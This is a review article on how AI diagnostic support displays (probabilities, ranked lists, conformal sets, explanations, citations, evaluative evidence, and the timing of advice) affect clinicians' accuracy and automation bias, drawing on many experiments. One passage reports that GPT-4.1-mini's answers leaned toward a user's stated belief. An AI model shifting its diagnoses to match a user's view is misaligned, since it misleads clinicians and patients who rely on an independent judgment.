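The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reports that the fall in accuracy came mainly from lower specificity. Clinicians more often accepted a disease the patient did not have, so most of the added mistakes look like commission errors. The experiment could not show whether clinicians neglected other diagnoses, because they rated only the three causes the model also rated.

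Clinicians gave likelihoods, but the main outcome was whether each assessment was correct, so the published figures cannot show how convinced clinicians were after using the biased model.

### Four ways to show a prediction about a skin lesion

How diagnostic support is displayed matters, as well as how accurate it is. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), an experiment led by Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler, compared four kinds of support. The 302 participants, more than half of them dermatologists, diagnosed images of pigmented skin lesions, first alone and then with help. Every lesion belonged to one of seven categories, such as melanoma or an ordinary mole.

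One display gave the AI's probability for each of the seven categories and raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Another gave a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and a third showed similar images with known diagnoses. Neither improved accuracy. The fourth showed the share of earlier human readers who had chosen each category, and it also improved accuracy.

The single probability of malignancy did not suit the task, because knowing that a lesion is probably benign does little to help a participant choose among seven categories. That probability might be more useful for deciding whether to take a biopsy. The experiment did not test a ranked list without probabilities, so it cannot show how much of the 13-point gain came from the probabilities and how much came from seeing which category the AI favored.

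Participants were more likely to change their diagnosis when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than it gave theirs. Nearly all switches were to the AI's first choice, and when participants kept a different diagnosis, the AI had usually ranked it second or third.

A diagnosis near the bottom of the display was therefore unlikely to be anyone's final answer. This resembles neglect of unlisted diagnoses, but it could be sensible if the AI's low probabilities were accurate. Some of the agreement with the AI would also have occurred without its influence, as it did among the Spanish family doctors.

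In a further test, Tschandl and colleagues took cases the AI had gotten right and changed the display to give a random wrong category the highest probability. The median gain of 9.5% among 155 participants became a median loss of 6.3%, and the change misled experts as well as beginners. This test probably exaggerates the harm from ordinary errors. A well-calibrated system usually gives a lower top probability when it is wrong, which can warn the reader, but here the wrong category received the high probability originally assigned to the right one.

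A newer system produced a similar gain. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, gave 41 clinicians probabilities from PanDerm, a model trained on more than two million skin images. The clinicians' accuracy on close-up images of lesions rose from 69% to 80%, while PanDerm alone reached 81%. In a separate test with 128 skin conditions, PanDerm improved non-dermatologist health workers' differential diagnoses by 16.5%. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2020 experiment. Both studies measured whether people chose the right diagnosis, not what probabilities they gave.

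### When the displayed number is wrong

A clinician who gives an AI's probability the right weight will still go wrong if that probability is inaccurate. Researchers usually measure this inaccuracy with expected calibration error. They sort a system's predictions into bins by stated probability, find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of predictions that were correct, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. If a system says 80% for 50 diagnoses and 30 of them (60%) are correct, the gap in that bin is 20 percentage points, or 0.20.

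Aletheia is a diagnostic system for East African clinics that runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. In *Aletheia* (2026), its designers Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.275 and describe the model as somewhat overconfident. They considered its probabilities too unreliable to be the main thing a clinician sees, so the screen lists diagnoses in order, with a bar and a severity label for each.

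The figure of 0.275 is unreliable because it comes from only ten test cases sorted into ten bins. A bin with one case always shows a gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. If the system gives a diagnosis a 75% probability, the gap is 25 points when the diagnosis is right and 75 points when it is wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated system would have an average gap of 37.5 points in such a bin. Aletheia may be badly calibrated, but this test is too small to show whether it is.

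A better reason for caution is that most of the training cases came from templates that the designers wrote, with probabilities based on their own knowledge rather than on records of how often patients had each disease. Another is that calibration appeared worst for the most critical conditions. Clinicians should test for those at low probabilities, so confusing 2% with 10% could change what they do.

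Replacing the number with a rank avoids false precision, but it also removes the probability that clinicians need to compare with a threshold. Aletheia's bars are still proportional to the model's probabilities, so a bar twice as long as the next suggests that its diagnosis is twice as likely. The display therefore conveys much of the information that the designers did not trust.

Another option is to correct the number before showing it. If a system gave some diagnoses a probability of 80% in past patients, and 60% of those diagnoses were right, the screen can show 60%. Agarwal and colleagues applied this kind of correction to their radiologists' answers to check their results. The correction requires many past patients with known diagnoses, and it can stop working when a clinic sees a different mix of patients.

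### Scores that leave nothing for other diagnoses

A system can also mislead by making the listed diagnoses total 100%. Image classifiers usually do this automatically, by turning their raw scores into shares of the categories they know. A list that cuts off the less likely conditions and rescales the rest has the same effect. Suppose a well-calibrated system considers every possible cause of a patient's breathlessness but displays only three:

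| | Probability among all diseases | Number shown after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 40% | 57% |
| Heart failure | 20% | 29% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 10% | 14% |
| Anything else | 30% | not shown |

A clinician who treats pneumonia at probabilities above 50% would treat this patient because of the rescaling. The probabilities of the three diseases are correct relative to each other, but the display leaves out the chance that the patient has a different disease. Anyone who knows that lists for similar patients contain the right diagnosis 70% of the time can correct for this on average by multiplying each displayed probability by 0.7, which turns 57% back into 40%.

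The seven categories in the skin-lesion experiment did not need a residual, because every test image belonged to one of them. A lesion outside those categories would still receive seven probabilities that total 100%. When Tschandl and colleagues applied the same AI to photographs that patients had taken of their own skin, some showed kinds of lesion missing from its training images, and others were of poor quality. It named the right condition for 53.9% of these images, compared with 76.2% otherwise.

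A display that shows a probability beside each diagnosis should make clear whether the conditions can coexist. A patient can have pneumonia and heart failure at once, so separate probabilities of 60% for each make sense in a study like Jabbour's. They would be impossible on a list of competing explanations, where only one diagnosis can be correct and the probabilities can't total more than 100%.

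A line reading "anything else: 30%" would account for the missing probability. Clinicians might still give it too little weight, as physicians did with unnamed possibilities in the 1995 experiments. None of the displays that Agarwal, Jabbour or Tschandl and their colleagues tested included such a line, so their results don't show whether it would help.

### Lists with a chosen coverage

A system can use conformal prediction to make its list long enough to include the correct diagnosis in a chosen share of cases, instead of giving each diagnosis a probability. The method starts with past patients whose diagnoses are known and whose data were not used to train the system.

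With 19 such patients and a target of 90%, the procedure has three steps:

1. For each patient, record the probability that the system gave to the correct diagnosis.
2. Put the 19 probabilities in order and take the second lowest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 8%.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis to which the system gives at least 8%.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19, the probability given to their true diagnosis is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 20 when compared with the 19 recorded ones. The list misses the diagnosis only if that probability is one of the two lowest, which happens 2 times in 20. The list therefore contains the true diagnosis 90% of the time, even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor probabilities make the lists longer.

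Two patients could receive very different lists:

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 82% | 34% |
| Heart failure | 10% | 26% |
| COPD | 5% | 21% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 3% | 19% |
| Diagnoses listed | Pneumonia, heart failure | All four |

Unlike an ordinary top-ten list, this list shows by its length how uncertain the system is, and its target indicates how much probability to reserve for diagnoses not on the list, on average 10%.

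The guarantee is an average, so coverage can still be low for unusual presentations. It also counts every omission equally, however serious the disease. The first patient's list leaves out pulmonary embolism at 3%, which may be high enough to justify a test. Finally, the system cannot list a disease outside its set of possible diagnoses. If more than a tenth of past patients had such diseases, their true diagnoses would have a probability of zero. The cut-off would then fall to zero, and no list the system could produce would meet a 90% target.

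*Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes CaRDI, a system meant to prevent dangerous omissions. It questions a patient, then returns a leading diagnosis and a "protected set" of alternatives. It keeps one set of probabilities for which disease is most likely and another for which diseases should stay under consideration. In the paper's example, a patient's answers may increasingly point to acid reflux without ruling out a heart attack.

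CaRDI scores each result with a loss that penalizes a wrong leading diagnosis and the omission of plausible alternatives, with larger penalties for severe diseases. The conformal step adds a safety margin to the system's own estimate of this loss. The guarantee therefore applies to the estimated loss, not to how often the protected set contains the patient's disease.

On 490 benchmark cases, the actual loss exceeded CaRDI's estimate 37% of the time without the margin and 7% with it. The uncorrected probabilities were evidently too optimistic, possibly because CaRDI treats a patient's findings as independent once the disease is known, so symptoms that usually occur together count more than once. The radiologists made a similar assumption when they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own.

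Removing the second set of probabilities barely affected the leading diagnosis, which was right in about 95% of cases without them and 96% with them. But omissions of severe alternatives rose from 30% with the complete system to 49% without these probabilities. Scoring only the leading diagnosis would have missed almost all of this difference.

CaRDI and Aletheia use language models with about three to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how well the leading models estimate disease probabilities. No clinicians took part in the CaRDI tests. A guaranteed list helps only if clinicians read to the end of it, but participants in the skin-lesion experiment rarely chose anything the AI ranked below third.

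### Ratings for findings the AI did not score

No published experiment appears to have randomized an AI list and also asked clinicians for probabilities, including for unlisted diagnoses and "anything else". Harada and colleagues randomized the list but did not collect probabilities. The 1995 abdominal-pain experiment collected them, but without using an AI's list.

The data for a partial test may already exist. Martin reports that the public dataset from the radiology experiment has about 2.18 million rows of ratings, excluding warm-up cases. Only 314,400 concern the 15 findings that CheXpert scored, and Martin concentrates on those, as do Agarwal and colleagues. The other roughly 1.87 million concern findings without an AI score, although many of these are narrow subtypes of broader findings, and radiologists may not have rated every one separately.

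Researchers could compare the radiologists' probabilities for unscored findings with and without the AI's numbers displayed. CheXpert never scores these findings, so a missing score is not evidence about a particular patient. This makes the comparison easier to interpret than one using a diagnosis list, where an omission is some evidence against a disease. If the probabilities for unscored findings fell when the AI's numbers were displayed, the most likely explanation would be that the numbers had drawn attention away from those findings, though a score for one finding can also be evidence about another. The fall might be larger with a diagnosis list, because its entries are alternative explanations for the same symptoms, while several findings can appear on one X-ray.

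## Showing explanations and citations with the diagnosis

A language model can write out its reasoning or quote the textbook passages it used, which gives clinicians more to check than a probability alone. They might catch a mistake by noticing that a reason does not fit the patient. But a fluent argument or a relevant-looking source can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. In Jabbour's experiment, image-based explanations did not protect clinicians from the biased model. Researchers have to report results for correct and incorrect advice separately to tell whether an explanation helps clinicians judge advice or only persuades them.

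### One diagnosis, five diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (published April 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* teaching series, giving 2,020 assessments. They typed their answers instead of choosing from options.

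A control group of 24 radiologists had no AI. The others saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists), five ranked diagnoses with a short justification for each (30), or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (23). In the table, "followed" means the radiologist's answer matched the AI's.

| | Single diagnosis | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
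|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first or only diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
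| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved accuracy. The rates in the table imply that radiologists who were shown this reasoning were right in at least 74% of cases, so the control group was right in about 62% or more.

By these figures, the differential format increased over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, radiologists followed the list at least twice as often as either of the other formats. They also followed it slightly less often when the AI was right, so the list seems to have made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

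### Differences in the advice itself

The formats also differed in the diagnoses they gave. One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and tumors in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. The single-diagnosis and step-by-step answers both correctly identified melanoma that had spread from the eye. The list of five diagnoses put metastatic carcinoma first, suggested that the eye mass might have spread from elsewhere, and omitted melanoma. A radiologist who did worse with this list may have been misled by its content, regardless of its format.

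The step-by-step answer was right in three more of the 20 cases than the list's first entry. If radiologists solved such cases 90% of the time with right advice and 30% of the time with wrong advice, those three cases alone would produce a gap of 9 percentage points between the two formats, close to the observed gap of 9.7.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of format from that of content with a model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. In that model, the odds of a right answer were still about 2.8 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the list. But the paper usually counts a list as correct if the answer appears anywhere on it, which was true in 80% of cases. If the model used that rule, it treated the two formats as equally accurate and did not adjust for the difference in how accurate their leading diagnoses were.

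The other analysis kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. Judging by the percentages, only eight cases qualified, and the AI was probably right in most or all of them because accuracy was so high. The list therefore does not seem to have reduced accuracy when the three formats gave equally good advice.

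The rates for wrong advice are also less certain than they look, partly because it is unclear how the researchers counted agreement with the list. The paper describes the list's rates as agreement with the first entry, and 13 lists ranked the right diagnosis first. But the list's percentages for correct advice convert to whole numbers of answers only if 16 lists counted as correct, which is the number that included the right diagnosis anywhere. The percentages for the other two formats convert without any such adjustment. If an answer counted as following the list when it matched any of the five entries, radiologists had five ways to agree with the list and only one way to agree with the other formats. Some radiologists would also have made the AI's mistake without seeing its advice, as many of the Spanish family doctors did.

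Spitzer and colleagues propose that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages radiologists from considering others, and they cite research on fault trees in support. This neglect of unlisted diagnoses was predicted in the 1990s, but their results are only indirect evidence for it. A direct measure would compare how often radiologists who saw the list and the control group named unlisted diagnoses when the list omitted the correct one.

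The researchers say the lists gave no explicit reasoning, but each entry had a justification, and the lists were slightly longer on average than the step-by-step answers (209 words against 189). The kind of reasoning may matter more than the amount. In the melanoma case, the list gave reasons for its first entry and against the other four, so it read more like a defense of one diagnosis than an open comparison.

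### Primary care physicians and skin images

Another 2026 experiment, led by Orson Xu, found no clear gain in accuracy from explanations. Nearly 800 laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's biomedical informatics department. Some saw only an AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation written by a language model.

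Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that physicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the explanation added, a difference that could be due to chance. But with the explanation, physicians' confidence corresponded better to whether they were right. An explanation may therefore help physicians judge when to be sure without producing more correct diagnoses, a benefit that a trial measuring only accuracy would not detect.

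When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 14.6% with the prediction alone and 21.1% with the explanation. Wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, though Columbia DBMI says the persuasive effect fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training. Checking an explanation requires knowledge of the disease, so a physician faced with a rare condition might respond more like a layperson.

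### Citations that seem to support the answer

A citation should be easier to check than an argument, because the clinician can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Their system, CORA, answers questions by searching clinical guidelines and a textbook, and cites the passages it used. For this test, it ran on Llama 4 Scout, which a clinic can run on its own computers.

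Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues use two rates to separate good reliance from bad:

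- Relative AI reliance covers decisions in which the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right. It is the share in which the physician adopted CORA's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers decisions in which the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept their own answer.

Ideally, both would be 100%. Someone who always followed CORA would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. The physicians scored 64.3% and 64.6%, but the averages hide a large difference between answers with and without apparent support:

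| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were less able to tell CORA's right advice from its wrong advice when a citation seemed to support it. With apparent support, they gave up their own answer 77% of the time when CORA was right and 65% when it was wrong, a difference of 12 points. Without apparent support, they did so 34% of the time when CORA was right and 8% when it was wrong, a difference of 26 points.

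They still had good reason to give the citations some weight. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority thought the citations supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when they did not. By these figures, apparent support multiplied the odds that CORA was right by about 1.9 and a lack of support multiplied them by about 0.27, so a lack of support was the stronger evidence. Nearly half of CORA's wrong answers (11 of 24) still had a citation that seemed to support them.

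CORA was also usually right when it disagreed with a physician. In the 219 decisions in the table, either CORA or the physician, but not both, was right at first. CORA was right in 171 and the physician in 48. Physicians' final answers were right in 141. They would have done better by adopting CORA's answer every time, even though they would have lost the 48 they first got right. On average, they relied on CORA too little, although they trusted some of its wrong answers too much.

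The researchers did not randomize perceived support. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more willing to see support for it. The researchers told them to judge support separately from correctness, but that is hard to do. The 34.8% figure comes from only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. To find out whether citations cause the problem, researchers would have to give physicians the same wrong answer and show only some of them a relevant but inconclusive passage.

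The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. Participants answered written questions, including some about treatment. Because every possible answer was on the screen, the study cannot show whether a citation for one disease makes clinicians less likely to think of another.

### Tumor-cell estimates in pathology

Pathologists who estimate a percentage can move part of the way toward an AI's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how far they moved, in an experiment with the same design as the group's earlier study of false confirmation. In the experiment, 28 pathology professionals estimated tumor-cell percentages alone and later with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the 20 images came with a ten-second countdown.

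The AI also marked the cells it had detected and showed example images to explain its reasoning. No group saw the estimate without these explanations, so the experiment cannot isolate their effect.

The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To measure automation bias, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments (7%), a participant who had been correct alone switched to the wrong side, in agreement with an incorrect AI estimate. In another 29, a participant who had been wrong alone switched to the correct side, in agreement with a correct AI estimate. The AI reduced the average error, but it may have done slightly more harm than good near the 25% threshold.

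The 7% figure is not comparable with Chanda's rates because it gives errors as a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. In the dermatology study, physicians gave up a right answer in 35% of the decisions where CORA could have misled them, but as a share of all assessments the rate would be 2.3% (17 of 736).

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring with a model that predicts a participant's AI-assisted estimate from their first estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.55 for the participant's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. Someone who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would move to about 29%, crossing the testing threshold.

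A weight of 0.44 does not necessarily indicate bias. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best combination is a simple average, which gives each a weight of 0.5. The 0.44 figure probably also overstates the AI's influence. Pathologists may improve on their first estimate just by looking at the image again, which would move them toward the AI's estimate whenever the AI is closer to the truth. The experiment did not include a second unaided reading, so it could not measure how often this happens. Some of the 38 harmful reversals may also be ordinary variation between two readings.

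A more encouraging result has the same problem. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Participants may have recognized better advice, but looking at the image again would also produce some of this difference.

Several conditions changed how much participants relied on the AI:

- **Time pressure:** the AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. Harmful reversals were equally common (19 each), but the average error in them was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4).
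- **Experience:** on a reliance scale from 0 to 1, each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15 years, was associated with a fall of 0.06.
- **Confidence:** each additional point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, was associated with a fall of 0.03 in reliance, and each point of confidence in the AI-assisted estimate with a rise of 0.08.

Only time pressure was randomized, so the association between confidence and reliance has more than one possible explanation. Pathologists may have felt confident because the AI agreed with them, or they may have moved toward the AI's answer because they felt confident in the AI.

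### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

In all these experiments, the AI gives an answer, or ranks one first, and then gives reasons to believe it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this approach encourages people to fixate on the AI's answer. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which gives the evidence for and against each hypothesis a person is considering and leaves the judgment to them.

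Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three most likely of seven possible conditions without picking one. When the clinician selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows the findings that support it, such as the lesion's color and tendency to bleed. The findings against it appear alongside, such as the lesion's asymmetric shape and recent change in color. The clinician can do the same for the other conditions.

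The proposal draws on research into how experts make decisions. Miller describes Rudolph's study of trainee anesthesiologists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best performers formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. If that holds for diagnosis, showing clinicians the evidence against a favored condition may help them more than showing them a longer list of alternatives.

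Miller also acknowledges that the approach takes more effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore this evidence too. It is meant for high-stakes decisions with enough time to examine the options, which would exclude much of a busy clinic's work.

Tests with laypeople have produced conflicting results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that participants classifying houses by price were more accurate when given evidence without a recommendation than when given a recommendation with an explanation. It also reports that evidence alone reduced over-reliance but slightly increased under-reliance.

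Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit. The 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. Kornowicz scored these estimates with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the person earns more than the median and 0.64 if not, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

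| What participants saw | Average Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| The AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| The probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only if they clicked to open it (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score could be due to chance (p = 0.154), but the version closest to Miller's proposal had the worst average. Only 63% of that group opened the evidence on both sides for all four people. The AI was also not very accurate, with a score of 0.178, so there was little to gain from using it well.

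*From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest clinical test. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists looked for fractures in 18 difficult spinal X-rays, first alone and then with AI support. The AI highlighted the areas of the image that favored each of two opposing diagnoses, without recommending either. Experienced participants became more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045), and confidence rose. Less experienced participants benefited less, perhaps because they had more trouble weighing two opposing explanations.

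That is encouraging but weak evidence. Participants always worked alone first, so a second look at the X-ray could explain part of the gain. No group received an ordinary recommendation, so the study cannot show that withholding one reduces automation bias. It also could not test whether clinicians neglect other diagnoses, because there were only two opposing answers.

### Unlisted diagnoses in an evidence display

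Miller's skin-lesion tool still presents a list, because it highlights three of the seven conditions. Highlighting several conditions may keep clinicians from fixating on one, but it doesn't help them consider conditions outside the group. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) similarly describes evaluative AI as a system that filters out unlikely conditions before presenting evidence about the rest. A clinician would then read several findings about each listed diagnosis but none about the others.

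Under support theory, showing explanations and citations could shift the probabilities in either direction. Suppose the three listed diagnoses have seven units of support between them, and the unlisted ones would have three if someone named them. A clinician who gave the unlisted diagnoses their full weight would leave 30% for them. If lumping them together halves their support, the clinician leaves 1.5/8.5, or 18%. Reading the evidence for the listed diagnoses might raise their support to nine and reduce the share left for unlisted ones to 14%, while reading the evidence against them might lower their support to five and raise that share to 23%.

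The limited evidence suggests that such displays narrow attention. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had made their estimates, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 personal characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. In *From Evidence to Decision*, participants who saw evidence without a recommendation relied more on that evidence and less on their own background knowledge. Clinicians need background knowledge to think of a disease the system left out. However, both studies used laypeople, and neither task had any unlisted answers.

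Another version of evaluative AI could avoid the problem by letting the clinician name the hypothesis. A clinician who suspected aortic dissection could then ask for the evidence for and against it, whether or not the system rated it likely. This would help only with diseases the clinician had already thought of. The system's answer might also lean toward the clinician's suspicion, as GPT-4.1-mini's answers leaned toward a user's belief when Li and colleagues added it to the question.

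Findings that none of the listed diagnoses explains may be the most useful evidence for diseases that neither the clinician nor the system has named. For example, a list for chest pain might contain only muscle strain, acid reflux and anxiety. If the patient's blood pressure differs between arms, a note that none of these diagnoses explains the difference would be evidence for "anything else" and might lead the clinician to think of aortic dissection.

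## Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

A clinician can read an AI's list before or after forming an opinion, and each order has a drawback. Reading it first may determine which diagnoses the clinician considers and which questions they ask the patient. Clinicians who have already settled on a diagnosis may ignore the list or treat it as confirmation, and there were hints of the latter in the 2022 family-doctor experiments.

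According to AHRQ, a US health research agency, some emergency physicians thought AI-generated lists at triage could reduce bias, while others thought they could introduce it. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically described thinking first and then using a language model to check or challenge their ideas.

### A diagnosis generator used early or late

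Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues compared the two orders in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (2021), using Isabel, the diagnosis generator later tested in Swiss emergency departments. They gave 16 written cases to 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practicing physicians. Everyone began with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and listed as many diagnoses as seemed relevant.

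The early group then used Isabel, revised their lists, read the rest of the case, and revised again. The late group read the rest of the case and revised their lists before using Isabel.

| | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| First list, from the main complaint | 5.6 diagnoses, 12% with the answer | 5.1 diagnoses, 11% with the answer |
| Second list | 8.0 diagnoses, 19% (after Isabel) | 5.3 diagnoses, 21% (after the full case) |
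| Final list | 7.1 diagnoses, 25% (after the full case) | 6.2 diagnoses, 30% (after Isabel) |

The late group's final lists were shorter but contained the correct diagnosis more often, by 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 8). The late group spent an average of 189 seconds on Isabel, compared with 89 seconds in the early group.

The late group's advantage may have come from better suggestions. Participants in the early group could enter only the main complaint, while those in the late group could enter findings from the whole case. To test timing alone, researchers would have to show both groups the same list.

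The results give little sign that the early list kept people attached to their first ideas. With the full case and no help from Isabel, the late group had the correct diagnosis on 21% of its lists. The early group reached 25% with the full case, but it had one more chance to revise. The study had no group that revised without Isabel, so a second look may account for part of the improvement in both groups.

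The researchers predicted in the trial's ISRCTN registration, *Enhancing Clinicians’ diagnostic Hypotheses with Electronic Differential Diagnosis support*, that early use would bring the greatest improvement, but in the published paper they predicted that late use would improve accuracy more.

Kostopoulou and colleagues found that late suggestions barely helped British family doctors. Sibbald and colleagues point out that those doctors had already committed to one diagnosis, while their own participants were refining a list. Someone can add an entry to a list without giving up their first answer. A 2006 study of the Isabel program, *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, fits this explanation. Its 76 participants made their own plans before consulting Isabel. They then added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 12.5% of 751 case episodes and deleted no clinically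 significant ones, though they dropped some important tests.

### One suggestion after the physician's own list

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment in which every physician answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. The participants included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, who looked at photographs of skin diseases and gave up to three diagnoses for each. If their answer did not match the AI's, they saw its single suggestion and chose to keep their list, add the suggestion, or make it their leading diagnosis. They then learned the correct answer.

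One version of the AI was right 47% of the time. With its help, physicians improved on the eight main diseases in the experiment:

| | Dermatologists | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, before and after | 27% → 36% | 13% → 22% |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, before and after | 37% → 60% | 17% → 47% |

Almost none of the second gain came from the longer list. The final figures were still 59% and 46% when the researchers replaced each physician's third diagnosis with the accepted suggestion instead of adding it as a fourth.

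Wrong suggestions seemed to do little harm. Physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the answers where the AI was wrong. However, that percentage seems to be out of all such answers, including those where the physician's leading diagnosis was already wrong. Dermatologists were initially right about a quarter of the time, so they could have lost up to about 7% of their correct answers, and primary care physicians up to about 15%. When all three of a physician's own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time and primary care physicians 14%.

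The screen layout still influenced physicians who had answered first. Moving the button for a new leading diagnosis from the top of the screen to the bottom made physicians choose it 9 percentage points less often. The move also lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 for primary care physicians, about as much as the AI had raised it.

Feedback seems to have helped physicians judge how much to trust the AI. Some physicians used an artificially improved version that was right 84% of the time. On images where both versions made the same suggestion, dermatologists updated their lists 47% of the time with the improved version and 40% with the ordinary one. Primary care physicians updated theirs 61% of the time with the improved version and 54% with the ordinary one. Because the suggestions were identical, the difference probably came from what physicians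 had learned on other images.

The experiment cannot show whether agreement falsely reassures physicians, because those whose answers matched the AI's went straight to the correct answer. It also collected little useful information about certainty, because most physicians left the 0% to 100% confidence slider at its starting position of 50%.

### Both orders with a language model

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders using a customized GPT-4. In late 2024 and early 2025, 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The cases and the reasoning score came from the earlier GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues.

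In the AI-first group, 27 physicians read the AI's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before giving their own answers. The 43 physicians in the AI-second group first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The AI gave its own analysis, then a synthesis that criticized each diagnosis and showed where the AI and the physician agreed and disagreed. These physicians could then revise their answers. The AI-first group could also ask for a synthesis.

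| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16), but that analysis treated each physician's cases as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

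The conventional-resources score comes from the AI-second group's first answers, before they consulted the AI, so some of that group's improvement may come from considering the case a second time. After physicians consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Physicians could score higher with the AI first even if they anchored on its answers. The AI scored 12 points higher than physicians using conventional resources, so a physician who copied it would usually have done better. Anchoring would lower scores only where the AI was wrong, and the trial did not report those cases separately. Everett and colleagues cite earlier radiology research that found anchoring when the AI's opinion came first.

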